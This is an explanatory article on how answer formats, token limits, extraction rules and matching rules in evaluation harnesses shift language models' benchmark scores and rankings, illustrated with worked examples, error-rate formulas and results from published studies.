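# How answer formats and grading rules change model rankings on reasoning tests

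## How a model's answer becomes a score and a place in a ranking

A reasoning benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. The questions may come from school mathematics, olympiads, the sciences or law. Every model gets the same questions, software marks each response right or wrong, and the percentage of right answers is the model's score. AI developers publish these scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

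A benchmark fixes the questions and the answer key. It often leaves open how a model should write its answer, how software will find that answer in a response that may run to thousands of words, and how closely the answer must match the key. Whoever runs the test decides these things, and their decisions can greatly affect scores and rankings. In 2025, the company Hugging Face replaced the grading software for one mathematics test on its Open LLM Leaderboard and rescored 3,751 models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 points and the top 20 changed substantially.

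### One question through the harness

A harness is the software that prompts a model, collects its responses and scores them. One question it might send to a model comes from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with 1,319 questions in its test set. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for two dollars each. The model has to work out how much she earns each day. She sells nine eggs, so the correct answer in the key is 18.

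The harness first places the question inside a prompt template, a fixed text with instructions. Under the template in the UK AI Security Institute's *GSM8K* documentation, the model must finish with a line that consists of "ANSWER:" and its answer. Other harnesses use different wording, even for the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, compared four templates for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and all four differed. When it then varied the prompt and the randomness of the output for one open model, gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI could not distinguish this spread from chance on so few questions.

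The model now generates its response until it stops or reaches a length limit set in the harness. If the limit is too low, the text breaks off before the answer appears. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens (fragments of words). The model scored 51.55%, and 59.2% of its responses hit the limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%.

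Suppose the response to the duck problem finishes and its last line gives the answer as $18.00. An extraction rule, often a text pattern, picks out whatever follows the "ANSWER:" marker. If the rule finds nothing, the result is a parse failure, which harnesses usually score as wrong even if the response contains the right answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five extraction rules to the output of five reasoning models. It includes a Qwen3-32B response from which different rules extracted different final answers. The paper records parse failures as "N/A".

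In the duck example, extraction succeeds, but the extracted answer is "$18.00" and the key is "18". Exact match accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the key, so it would reject this one. To avoid that, a harness can first normalise the answer by rewriting it in a standard form, for instance by removing currency signs, commas and trailing zeros. Verma lists 18, 18.0 and $18 as forms of one correct answer. After normalisation, the two strings match and the response is marked correct.

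The harness then averages each model's marks, and sorting the averages produces the ranking. On GSM8K, a single question moves the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The four olympiad-style tests in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) have only 30 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The study therefore collected 80 responses to every question from every model. Models next to each other in a ranking can have very similar scores. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) compared small models on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. The best two scored 94.01% and 93.85%, so a change of 0.2 percentage points would have reversed their order.

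Some benchmarks grade answers in other ways. For a multiple-choice question, a harness can use likelihood scoring, which generates no text and counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. For an answer in free prose, the harness can use a judge model, a second language model that decides whether the answer is correct. Both methods still mark each answer right or wrong, so the arithmetic below applies to them too.

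### Strict and lenient rules

Prignano and colleagues grade each response under three extraction rules. The strict rule accepts only a well-formed final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula. The lenient rule also accepts a plausible final answer in the wrong form. The permissive rule accepts the correct value anywhere in the response. During training, they track the gaps between the three scores and the rates of truncated and malformed output, because a model can gain points just by learning to write its answers in the right place.

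A typical lenient rule has a fallback for responses that don't put the answer in the expected format. For GSM8K and a contest from 2025, *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) takes the first number inside the last box in the response. If there is no box, it takes the last number in the final 160 characters.

The duck problem shows how each kind of rule can fail. Under the strict rule, a response that ends with "Janet makes 18 dollars a day" but has no box is a parse failure, even though the answer is right. The fallback rule accepts that response because 18 is the last number, but it rejects a correct response that ends with "Janet makes 18 dollars a day from 9 eggs", where the last number is 9. The permissive rule accepts both. It would also accept a wrong response that reaches 18, then multiplies by seven, giving weekly instead of daily earnings, and concludes that Janet makes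 126 dollars.

A strict rule mostly errs by rejecting right answers, and a permissive rule mostly errs by accepting wrong ones, but loosening a rule can also lower the score. Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K in three ways. Taking the last number in the response gave 90.37%. Taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%, since some responses had their final value elsewhere. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or for a closing equals sign, gave 54.59%, because those patterns also occurred in the middle of calculations and the rule extracted intermediate results. Verma does not treat any of the three as the correct rule for mathematics in general.

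### The formula for the measured score

Two rates describe any grader's errors. The false-negative rate, f, is the share of a model's correct answers that the grader marks wrong. The false-positive rate, g, is the share of the model's wrong answers that the grader marks correct. Prignano and colleagues found both kinds of error when they applied a published grader to a set of research-level mathematics questions, and they switched to different software for that set.

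Let a be the true share of questions that the model answers correctly. The grader passes a fraction 1 − f of these. Of the remaining share, 1 − a, it wrongly passes a fraction g. The measured score s is the sum:

s = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation for judge models and traces the correction based on it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The relation also applies to graders that aren't language models. It gives the expected score, and the actual score on a test will vary somewhat around that by chance.

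Collecting the terms in a gives a more useful form:

s = g + a(1 − f − g)

If all models share the same f and g, the measured score is a linear function of the true one, and the measured gap between any two models is their true gap multiplied by (1 − f − g). With f = 0.10 and g = 0.05, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly scores 73%, and one that answers 72% correctly scores 66.2%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.8 (8 × 0.85), but the better model still ranks higher.

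The models keep their order as long as f + g is below 1. At exactly 1, every model would score g regardless of ability, and above 1 the ranking would reverse, though a grader that bad would be easy to notice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) uses the factor 1 − f − g, which statisticians call Youden's J, as a measure of a judge model's quality. Even when the order holds, a small J narrows the gaps between models' scores, which makes them harder to tell from chance on a short test.

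Grading errors can change models' scores by different amounts even when the error rates are the same for every model. In the example, the stronger model loses 7 points and the weaker one 5.8. Lee and colleagues point out that the bias also changes sign: the measured score is too high when a is below g/(f + g) and too low when a is above it. For a judge with f = 0.10 and g = 0.30, this threshold is 75%. For the error rates in the example it is one third, so only models that get fewer than a third of the questions right receive inflated scores.

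A harness can apply the same rule to every model and still grade some models less accurately than others. A model that reliably ends with the requested line has hardly any parse failures, while an equally able model that tends to end with a friendly sentence may have many. Error rates can also differ because the models get different questions right, and some answers, such as sets or matrices, are harder to compare than a whole number. These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose the harness never marks a wrong answer correct. If model A answers 80% of questions correctly but has 15% of those answers marked wrong, it scores 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. If model B answers 72% correctly and has 2% of those marked wrong, it scores 0.72 × 0.98, or 70.6%.

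| Error rates | Model | True share correct | f | g | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | A | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 73.0% |
| Shared | B | 72% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 66.2% |
| Unequal | A | 80% | 0.15 | 0 | 68.0% |
| Unequal | B | 72% | 0.02 | 0 | 70.6% |

With model B's error rate at 2%, model A loses its lead once its own error rate passes 11.8%. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a study of how the choice of human annotators affects leaderboards, gives the general condition that two models trade places only if the difference between their shifts in score exceeds the gap between them. At an error rate of 15%, A loses 12 points while B loses 1.4, and the difference of 10.6 is larger than the original gap of 8.

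Fiedler documents a reversal of this kind on real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%. A judge model, Mistral Large, scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. It rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct responses but only 1% of Qwen's, and it accepted more than 60% of the wrong responses from either model. Fiedler estimated those rates on a separate third of the questions. With these rates, the formula predicts scores of 72.4% for Gemma and 88.0% for Qwen, which are several points too high but correctly place Qwen ahead.

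The judge in that experiment had to decide whether each model's reasoning led to the correct option, without seeing the final letter or the answer key. A grader that only compares an answer with a key should make far fewer mistakes. But the true gap was 4.8 points, and when models on a leaderboard are a fraction of a point apart, much smaller differences in f are enough to change their order.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

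A rank correlation expresses the agreement between two orderings of the same models as a number from −1 to 1. Much of the work on benchmarks uses Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models, of which there are n(n − 1)/2 for n models, and checks whether both rankings put the same model ahead. If C pairs keep their order and D pairs swap, then

tau = (C − D)/(C + D)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for a complete reversal, and near 0 for unrelated rankings. Since C + D is the total number of pairs, the share of pairs that change order is (1 − tau)/2. This share is 5% for a tau of 0.90 and 20% for a tau of 0.60.

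In 2023, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* published scores for eight models under three implementations of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One implementation had the model write the letter of its answer, and another compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Between these two, 3 of the 28 pairs of models swap order, which makes tau 0.79 and the swapped share 11%. Two of the three swaps moved Falcon-40B past LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B into first place. Tau counts every swap equally, whether it happens at the top or the bottom of the ranking and whether the reversal is by a tenth of a point or ten points, so tau alone doesn't show whether the leading model changed.

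Ties complicate the conversion, and they are common on tests with 30 questions. A variant, tau-b, accounts for ties by dividing C − D by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* uses tau-b to compare 72 methods of turning the same set of marks into a ranking of 20 models. Average agreement with the reference ranking was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the test, and the methods that agreed least scored between 0.68 and 0.79. Without ties, a value of 0.94 for 20 models corresponds to about 6 swapped pairs out of 190, and 0.68 to about 30.

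A perfect tau is weaker evidence than it looks when the leaderboard is short. Jha ranked six models by the preferences of expert annotators and again by those of crowdworkers, and the two rankings were identical. But switching annotators changed some models' scores more than others. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, while the closest pair of models was 0.8 points apart. Jha estimated that this pair had a 38% chance of swapping places. Spreading ten models over the same range of scores would raise the probability of at least one change in rank from 28% to 86%, and with twenty models a change would be almost certain. These scores came from preference labels, not marks in mathematics, but the same argument applies to any grader for which the gaps between scores and the size of the unequal shifts are known.

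When all models share the same f and g, with f + g below 1, tau is 1 however far the scores have moved, so no rank correlation can detect the error. This does little harm to a reader who wants to know which model is better, but it matters to anyone who compares a score with a fixed cutoff. In the example with shared errors, the model that truly answers 80% of the questions correctly scores 73% and would miss a cutoff of 75%, although no model has changed place. In the example with unequal errors, A and B change places, but both stay above a cutoff of 65%. Real graders make both kinds of error at once. The shared part matters particularly where a company's safety policy or a law sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it requires further assessment or safeguards.

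## Asking for an answer and finding it in the response

The prompt template, the length limit and the extraction rule are separate settings in a harness, but they depend on one another. For example, a rule that searches for an "ANSWER:" line works only if the prompt asks for that line and the model writes it before reaching the length limit.

### Length limits

The two runs of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K described above, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens, are from a series of seven. Verma used the same model, prompts and extraction rule in every run and changed only the token limit.

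| Limit (tokens) | Responses that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The same model's accuracy rises from almost zero to 93% as the token limit increases. Most of the rise comes between 128 and 512 tokens, because most of the model's solutions are about that long. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, only 7 of the 1,319 final answers changed, and the average response grew from 290 tokens to 293. A generous limit therefore adds few tokens on this benchmark, and an evaluator can spot a limit that is too low by counting the responses that reach it.

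A token limit that suits one model may be too low for another. Reasoning models write out their thinking in a separate block before they answer, and that block counts toward the limit. With thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used every token on thinking and never reached an answer. It scored 8.4%, presumably because the extraction rule found a few correct numbers in the unfinished text. With thinking off, it scored 51.55% under the same limit. If a leaderboard sets one low limit for all models, those that think longest lose the most points.

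This may have happened to Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared seven open models and allowed 512 tokens per response on GSM8K. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 4.2% at best, and the extraction rule found no answer in at least 95.8% of its responses. The study's explanation is that the model produces long traces, repeats its instructions and often doesn't finish with an answer in the required form. But its GSM8K responses averaged about 2,000 characters, or close to 500 tokens at the usual four characters per token, so many of them may have been cut off by the token limit.

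### Templates and worked examples

A prompt template can prevent a model from writing out its reasoning. Manik and Wang tried different templates on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Their original step-by-step prompt allowed only the answer letter as output. A revised version allowed up to four short reasoning steps, followed by a final line with the letter. Average accuracy across four models was 57.9% with the original and 89.3% with the revision. Some of the difference came from how answers were extracted. Using an alternative parser on the same outputs gave 72.9% and 92.0%, which still leaves a gap of 19 points.

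Templates can also conflict with habits that a model acquired in training. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that they first failed to reproduce published results using prompts from a training data set, which asked for a last line of "Answer:" followed by the answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3 models scored 20 to more than 40 points below the figures in their developers' report. The team then tested four sizes of Qwen3 with the "Answer:" instruction, with an instruction to put the answer in `\boxed{}`, and with no format instruction. On MATH-500, scores were at most 2.1 points lower with no format instruction than with the box instruction, which suggests that the models box their answers by default. The "Answer:" instruction had a much larger effect than omitting the format instruction.

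| Model | MATH-500, boxed answer | MATH-500, "Answer:" line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 52.8% |

The 8B model moves from last place to first. But the scoring changed between the two columns along with the instruction. For boxed answers, the software took the contents of the box and checked whether they were mathematically equivalent to the answer key. For "Answer:" lines, it searched for the marker and required an exact match.

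To separate the causes, Sang and colleagues counted the responses that put the right answer in a box, where the "Answer:" rule missed it. These made up 18.1% of the 4B model's responses but only 2.7% of the 32B model's. Across MATH-500 and two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination combined, the 4B model lost about 39 points in total and the 32B model lost about 28. Missed boxes explain nearly half the loss for the smallest model and about a tenth for the largest.

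The team takes the remainder as a sign that the instruction also made the models reason worse. That is possible, but the exact-match requirement could also explain it. A model that obeys the instruction but writes a correct fraction in an unexpected form also gets no credit, and the larger models seem to have obeyed more often. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Boxed answers also caused failures on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the grading software was again part of the problem.

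Many harnesses put a few solved questions in the prompt, partly to demonstrate the format. The order of these examples can affect accuracy. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, its accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. With only one model and five orders, this is weak evidence of the typical effect. Model rankings can be more stable. Manik and Wang ranked seven models on a weighted average of four benchmarks, with and without worked examples, and only 2 of the 21 pairs of models changed order (a Kendall's tau of 0.81).

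### One response under five rules

Different extraction rules can extract different answers from the same response. Suppose the duck problem is a multiple-choice question with the options (A) 32, (B) 26, (C) 18 and (D) 9, and a model's response ends like this: "The correct answer is (C), 18 dollars. Option (B) forgets the muffins. A quick check: 18 / 2 = 9."

The first four rules in the table are simplified versions of rules from *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*. The last one is for the version of the question without options.

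| Rule | What it looks for | What it extracts | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Text after "The answer is" | Nothing, because of the word "correct" | Wrong |
| "Answer is" | A letter after any of several phrases, including "correct answer is" | C | Right |
| Flexible | The last letter in brackets | B | Wrong |
| Last letter | The last A, B, C or D standing alone | A, from "A quick check" | Wrong |
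| Last number | The last number in the text | 9 | Wrong |

A person would read this response as C without hesitation, but only one of the five rules does. On the real Qwen3-32B response that the paper examines, only the flexible rule works, though it failed on the ducks. The strict rule again finds nothing. The "answer is" rule fails this time too, because it picks up an answer from the middle of the model's thinking and misses the conclusion, which contains typesetting commands and gives the option's text instead of its letter. A rule written for the format that Qwen3's developers recommend finds the box, but the box contains the option's text, so it can't match a key that consists of a letter. The last-letter rule returns "C", which is a unit of measurement inside the option.

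Adding more patterns doesn't necessarily help. When Verma scored one set of GSM8K responses under three rules, the rule with the most patterns gave a score almost 36 points lower than the rule that just took the last number.

### Extraction rules and rankings

Verma's experiment used one model, so it shows how much a score can change but not whether a ranking would. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* tests five models: three sizes of Qwen3 and two 8-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, here called R1-Llama and R1-Qwen3. The table below gives their GSM8K scores. The last row uses a method, described below the table, in which the model restates its answer.

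| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama | R1-Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 33.3% | 33.5% | 19.3% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
| "Answer is" | 89.6% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 63.1% | 83.4% |
| Requested format | 93.5% | 92.2% | 88.6% | 54.8% | 85.8% |
| Restated answer | 95.0% | 93.8% | 91.1% | 76.0% | 91.1% |

Qwen3-8B ranks last under the flexible rule and first under the "answer is" rule. Nine of the ten pairs of models change order between these two rows, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.8. In the third row, the prompt also changed to request the format, so the row doesn't isolate the effect of extraction.

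An evaluator who saw a score of 19% for a model that normally gets about 90% would probably suspect the flexible rule and look at some responses. Smaller errors are harder to notice. On MMLU, the strict rule ranked the three Qwen3 models 8B, 32B, 14B, and the "answer is" rule reversed that order. The ranking was fairly stable on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more options. The "answer is" rule, the last-letter rule, the harness's own rule and the restated answers all put Qwen3-32B first, followed by Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Qwen3 and R1-Llama. Qwen3-32B's score varied from 66.8% to 77.0% across those four methods, but the gaps between the models were wide enough that the order did not change.

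Unlike these comparisons, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a language model for European languages, includes the correct marks for each response. For an appendix on grading, human annotators marked three other models' answers to 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, 1,200 responses in all. The prompt had asked the models to finish with "the answer is X", and the same responses were also graded by pattern matching. Each cell in the table gives the pattern-matching score first and the human graders' score second.

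| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84% / 89% | 79% / 85% | 80% / 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% / 66% | 59% / 73% | 59% / 59% |
| GSM8K | 57% / 92% | 59% / 90% | 82% / 93% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42% / 50% | 54% / 62% | 46% / 46% |

On MMLU, pattern matching puts Gemma one point ahead of Qwen, but human graders put Qwen five points ahead. The report attributes this largely to Gemma's stricter adherence to the requested format. Pattern matching also places Gemma above Llama on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, while human graders rank Llama higher on both. On GSM8K, the two methods rank Qwen and Llama in opposite order. In total, the order reverses in four of the twelve pairs. Pattern matching also shows a tie between Qwen and Gemma on MMLU-Pro, where human graders found a 14-point gap.

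A hundred questions are too few to establish which of these models is better, but they are enough to show the effect of grading, because both graders marked the same responses. Assuming the patterns never accepted a wrong answer, the false-negative rates on GSM8K were about 38% for Llama, 34% for Qwen and 12% for Gemma. Gemma's rate is more than 20 points below the other two, and in the first section's worked example, a difference of 13 points was enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

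In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) describe a similar case outside reasoning. Five models sorted 200 news articles into four topics. With the original parser, Llama 3.3 70B came last whenever the prompt contained worked examples. When there were five examples, the parser found no label in 76% of the model's responses. A corrected parser reduced this to 2% and raised the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.26 to 0.79. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the correction moved the model from fourth place to first.

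The parser caused most of the apparent weakness, but not all of it. Even with the corrected parser, Llama did worse with examples than without, and with two examples it was still last. The cause of the parse failures is unclear. Dwivedi and Soni blame long-winded responses and quote one that ends with the label "World", but the original code, as they print it, searches for each label anywhere in the text and should have found that one. The quoted response also appears longer than the models' 20-token limit.

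### Asking the model to restate its answer

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* proposes avoiding elaborate extraction rules. After the model responds, the harness sends it the original question and its response, followed by "Answer:". The model then completes the line with its thinking mode off. For a multiple-choice question, the harness can take the option with the highest probability. For other questions, it only has to read a very short text.

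On MMLU, this method raised every model's score by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best of the five extraction rules for that model. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models by size, which the paper counts as evidence for the method because larger models in a family usually do better. This is a weak argument, because a benchmark is meant to find out which model is better, and an evaluator who keeps the method that gives the expected order can't find out whether that order is wrong.

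Human checks provide better support. The researchers read 300 responses where an extraction rule and the restated answer disagreed, and the restated answer matched their reading far more often. The advantage was smaller in absolute terms on GSM8K, where the restated answer was correct in 16.3% of the disagreements they examined and the extracted answer in 6.1%. Neither answer was correct in most of those cases.

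The method needs a second call to the model for every question, and according to the paper, the restated answer sometimes differs from the one in the response. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses broke off before the model had finished thinking. For these, the second call prompts the model for a conclusion it had not yet reached, whereas an extraction rule would usually record a failure or pick out a stray letter. Whether the answer from the second call deserves credit depends on whether the evaluator considers that call part of the test.

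Another result in the paper raises the same doubt. R1-Llama scored 68.8% on MMLU when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them. Qwen3-8B may be better at reading a muddled response, or it may sometimes answer the question itself. The paper recommends that each model restate its own answers, which at least prevents a stronger model from raising a weaker model's score.

### Whether a required format worsens reasoning

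An evaluator might try to prevent extraction errors by requiring a format that software can read reliably, commonly JSON, which stores information in labelled fields. But this requirement may itself lower accuracy. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) tested JSON and two similar formats. According to the summary in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), it found that format instructions considerably worsened reasoning and that stricter instructions did more damage. Fan also describes a critical reply from 2026, in which Yuan and colleagues used causal inference methods and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They suggest that the earlier losses may have come from other differences between the prompts.

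Newer experiments suggest that the effect of requesting a format depends on the model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four formats on mathematics, science and logic problems. When the prompt requested a format, each of the six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points of accuracy on average. Of the four commercial models, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, while three newer ones gained between 1.2 and 2.5.

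Many systems guarantee valid JSON by blocking, at each step, any token that would break the format. The study found that this blocking did less harm than asking for the format in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and in 36 of them it appeared with the request alone. Verma, however, blames the blocking rather than the request, so the cause of the harm remains unsettled.

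Extraction errors can exaggerate the harm. On MATH-500, the rule-based grader in *The Format Tax* repeatedly missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. The measured loss shrank when the researchers replaced that grader with a judge model. Older studies that relied on extraction rules may have counted some parsing failures as reasoning failures.

Requesting a format can change a ranking only if it affects some models' scores more than others. Combining the ten models' average scores with their average changes gives a Kendall's tau of 0.91 between the free-text and requested-format rankings. Only 2 of the 45 pairs of models switch order. In one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B leads GPT-5.4 nano 72.7% to 70.8% in free text but trails it 71.8% to 73.3% with a requested format.

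Fan had models either reason freely or fill in a detailed JSON form on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, and found much larger and more uneven losses.

| Model | Free reasoning | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |

Sonnet and Haiku score almost the same in free text but differ by 36 points in JSON, and the two OpenAI models reverse order. On GSM8K, which is much easier, using JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

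The result for Haiku seems to contradict *The Format Tax*, in which the same model gained slightly from format requests. The length limit accounts for much of the difference. Fan's form makes responses longer by requiring a statement of the problem, the known values, an approach and a check of every step, and much of Haiku's loss came from responses that ran out of tokens. But GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled the limit and no response reached it.

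To separate the effect of JSON from that of long instructions, Fan also gave the models a prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. GPT-4o mini scored 53.7% with this prompt, so about 9 of its 28 lost points came from the more demanding instructions and about 19 from the JSON. Most of the loss disappeared when the model could reason freely first and then convert its solution to JSON. *The Format Tax* reports a similar recovery for its open-weight models.

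Fan explains these results by spare capacity: a model can handle the format as well as the problem unless the problem already takes it to its limit. The contrast between GSM8K and the harder problems fits this idea, but the contrast between Sonnet and Haiku fits it less well, because the two do equally well in free text. Fan acknowledges that accuracy alone does not predict which models can handle the format, so the theory does little to help an evaluator identify vulnerable models beforehand. Strong models can lose accuracy too. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% under JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

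Most benchmark templates require far less than Fan's form, often just a single line. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested these lighter requirements on eight small models, using a corrected version of MMLU. In one prompt they asked for step-by-step reasoning in free text, and in another they asked for the answer as "Answer:" plus a letter. When they graded by pattern matching, the averages for the two prompts were nearly identical, 57.6% and 57.7%. When they used a model trained to extract answers, the averages were 60.3% for free reasoning and 58.0% for the fixed format. The gap was wider in science and mathematics, 47.2% against 43.6%.

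Pattern matching had hidden the benefit of free reasoning because it found no answer in 8.2% of the free responses, compared with only 0.6% of the constrained ones. But the constrained prompt also led to shorter responses with less reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the 2.3-point difference comes from the format itself. The ARC-Challenge experiment suggests that benchmarks can compromise by letting the model reason freely and prescribing only the format of the last line.

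### Whether a right answer in the wrong format should count

Even with a good template, some models will put the right answer in the wrong place, and evaluators disagree about what to do when that happens. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that minor differences such as bold or italic type should not affect a score in mathematics or general knowledge. It argues that formatting should be tested separately and points to IFEval, a benchmark that measures how well models follow explicit instructions. On this view, a score that mixes the two skills measures neither well. A reader who sees Gemma ahead of Qwen on MMLU will conclude that Gemma knows more, when it only formats its answers more reliably.

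Manik and Wang defend strict scoring because much of the output of language models goes to other software, which may be unable to use an answer it can't find. They keep the strict score as the main result and use a lenient one only to diagnose failures. Without worked examples, Phi-4-Reasoning scores 30.3% on ARC-Challenge under strict scoring and 84.9% under lenient scoring. They accept that the model may know the answers, but consider its failure to give them in the shared format a real defect for anyone who wants to deploy it without further work.

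The argument from deployment is strongest when the benchmark demands the same format as the software that will use the model, but benchmarks usually don't. Real interfaces also differ greatly from one another. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o mini scored 60% on hard mathematics problems in free text, 51% on the same problems in the provider's basic JSON mode, and 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call (a structured request to another program). A parse failure on an "ANSWER:" line is therefore weak evidence of which of these interfaces a model can handle.

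A high score on a separate formatting test such as IFEval may not guarantee that a grader can parse a model's answers. In the main results of *EuroLLM-22B*, Gemma-3-27B scores 80.7% on IFEval, slightly below Qwen-3-32B at 81.9% and Llama-3.3-70B at 82.8%, yet Gemma lost the fewest answers to pattern matching. Following instructions in general seems to be a different skill from ending a solution with the exact phrase a grader expects.

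The choice should therefore depend on what the score is for. A company that plans to feed answers into a program should test the model in that program's format and count unreadable output as failure. Someone who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem should accept any clear answer, since a person could read and use it. Verma similarly recommends the same validated extraction method for every model, unless the study is meant to measure formatting. Where both questions matter, an evaluator can publish a strict and a lenient score for every model. Manik and Wang's diagnostic table gives both only for Phi-4-Reasoning, so it can't show how the seven models would rank if correct answers in the wrong format counted.

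## Deciding whether an answer matches the key

After extraction, the harness compares the text of the model's answer with the key. Whole numbers cause little trouble, but fractions, intervals, sets and formulas can be written correctly in many ways, and the matching rule determines which forms the harness accepts.

### From identical text to equal value

Exact match and normalisation compare the answer and the key as text. For mathematics, normalisation first removes spaces and typesetting commands that only change an answer's appearance. Numeric tolerance converts both texts to numbers and accepts a small difference. Symbolic equivalence treats them as mathematical expressions and accepts the answer if the two are equal for all values of their variables.

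| Answer | Key | First rule that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| $18.00 | 18 | Normalisation |
| 0.333333 | 1/3 | Numeric tolerance |
| x² − 2x + 1 | (x − 1)² | Symbolic equivalence |
| k = 1 | 1 | Symbolic equivalence, with a rule for equations |
| {4, 1} | {1, 4} | Symbolic equivalence, with support for sets |
| A matrix containing 0.5 | The same matrix with 1/2 | Symbolic equivalence, with support for matrices |

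Many checkers use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A checker can have SymPy parse the answer and the key, subtract one expression from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. It can also substitute numbers for the variables and compare the values, as *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) does for some questions in its engineering benchmark.

A more advanced rule can reject answers that a simpler one accepts. If the key is 1/3, a numerical check with almost any tolerance accepts 0.333333, since the relative error is only one in a million, but a strict symbolic check rejects it because the two numbers are not equal. Harnesses therefore often apply several rules in turn and accept the answer if it passes any of them.

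Checking the answers in the last three rows of the table takes more than algebra. Taken literally, "k = 1" is an equation and 1 is a number, so a checker needs a rule that keeps only the right-hand side. For lists, it also needs a rule for whether order matters. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) instructs graders to ignore order unless the question specifies an ordered tuple or a vector. A program given only the answer and the key may not have enough information to apply this rule, since (3, 5) could be a point or a pair of solutions in any order.

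### The 2025 rescoring of 3,751 models

The mathematics test on the Open LLM Leaderboard was MATH-Hard, the 1,324 hardest problems in the MATH dataset. Each model saw five solved problems in its prompt and was supposed to end its own solution with the same words: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old grader searched for that sentence, converted the answer into a SymPy expression and compared it with the key. Hugging Face found that failures at all three stages caused the grader to mark correct answers wrong.

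| Stage | Input | Old grader's result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | No answer found |
| Extraction | "Concluding he has" 5 "cars", with the 5 in a box | No answer found |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 |
| Conversion | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | No answer found |
| Conversion | 100% | No answer found |
| Comparison | 0.333333 against 1/3 | Not equal |
| Comparison | k = 1 against 1 | Not equal |
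| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4} against {1, 4} | Not equal |
| Comparison | A matrix against an identical matrix | Not equal |

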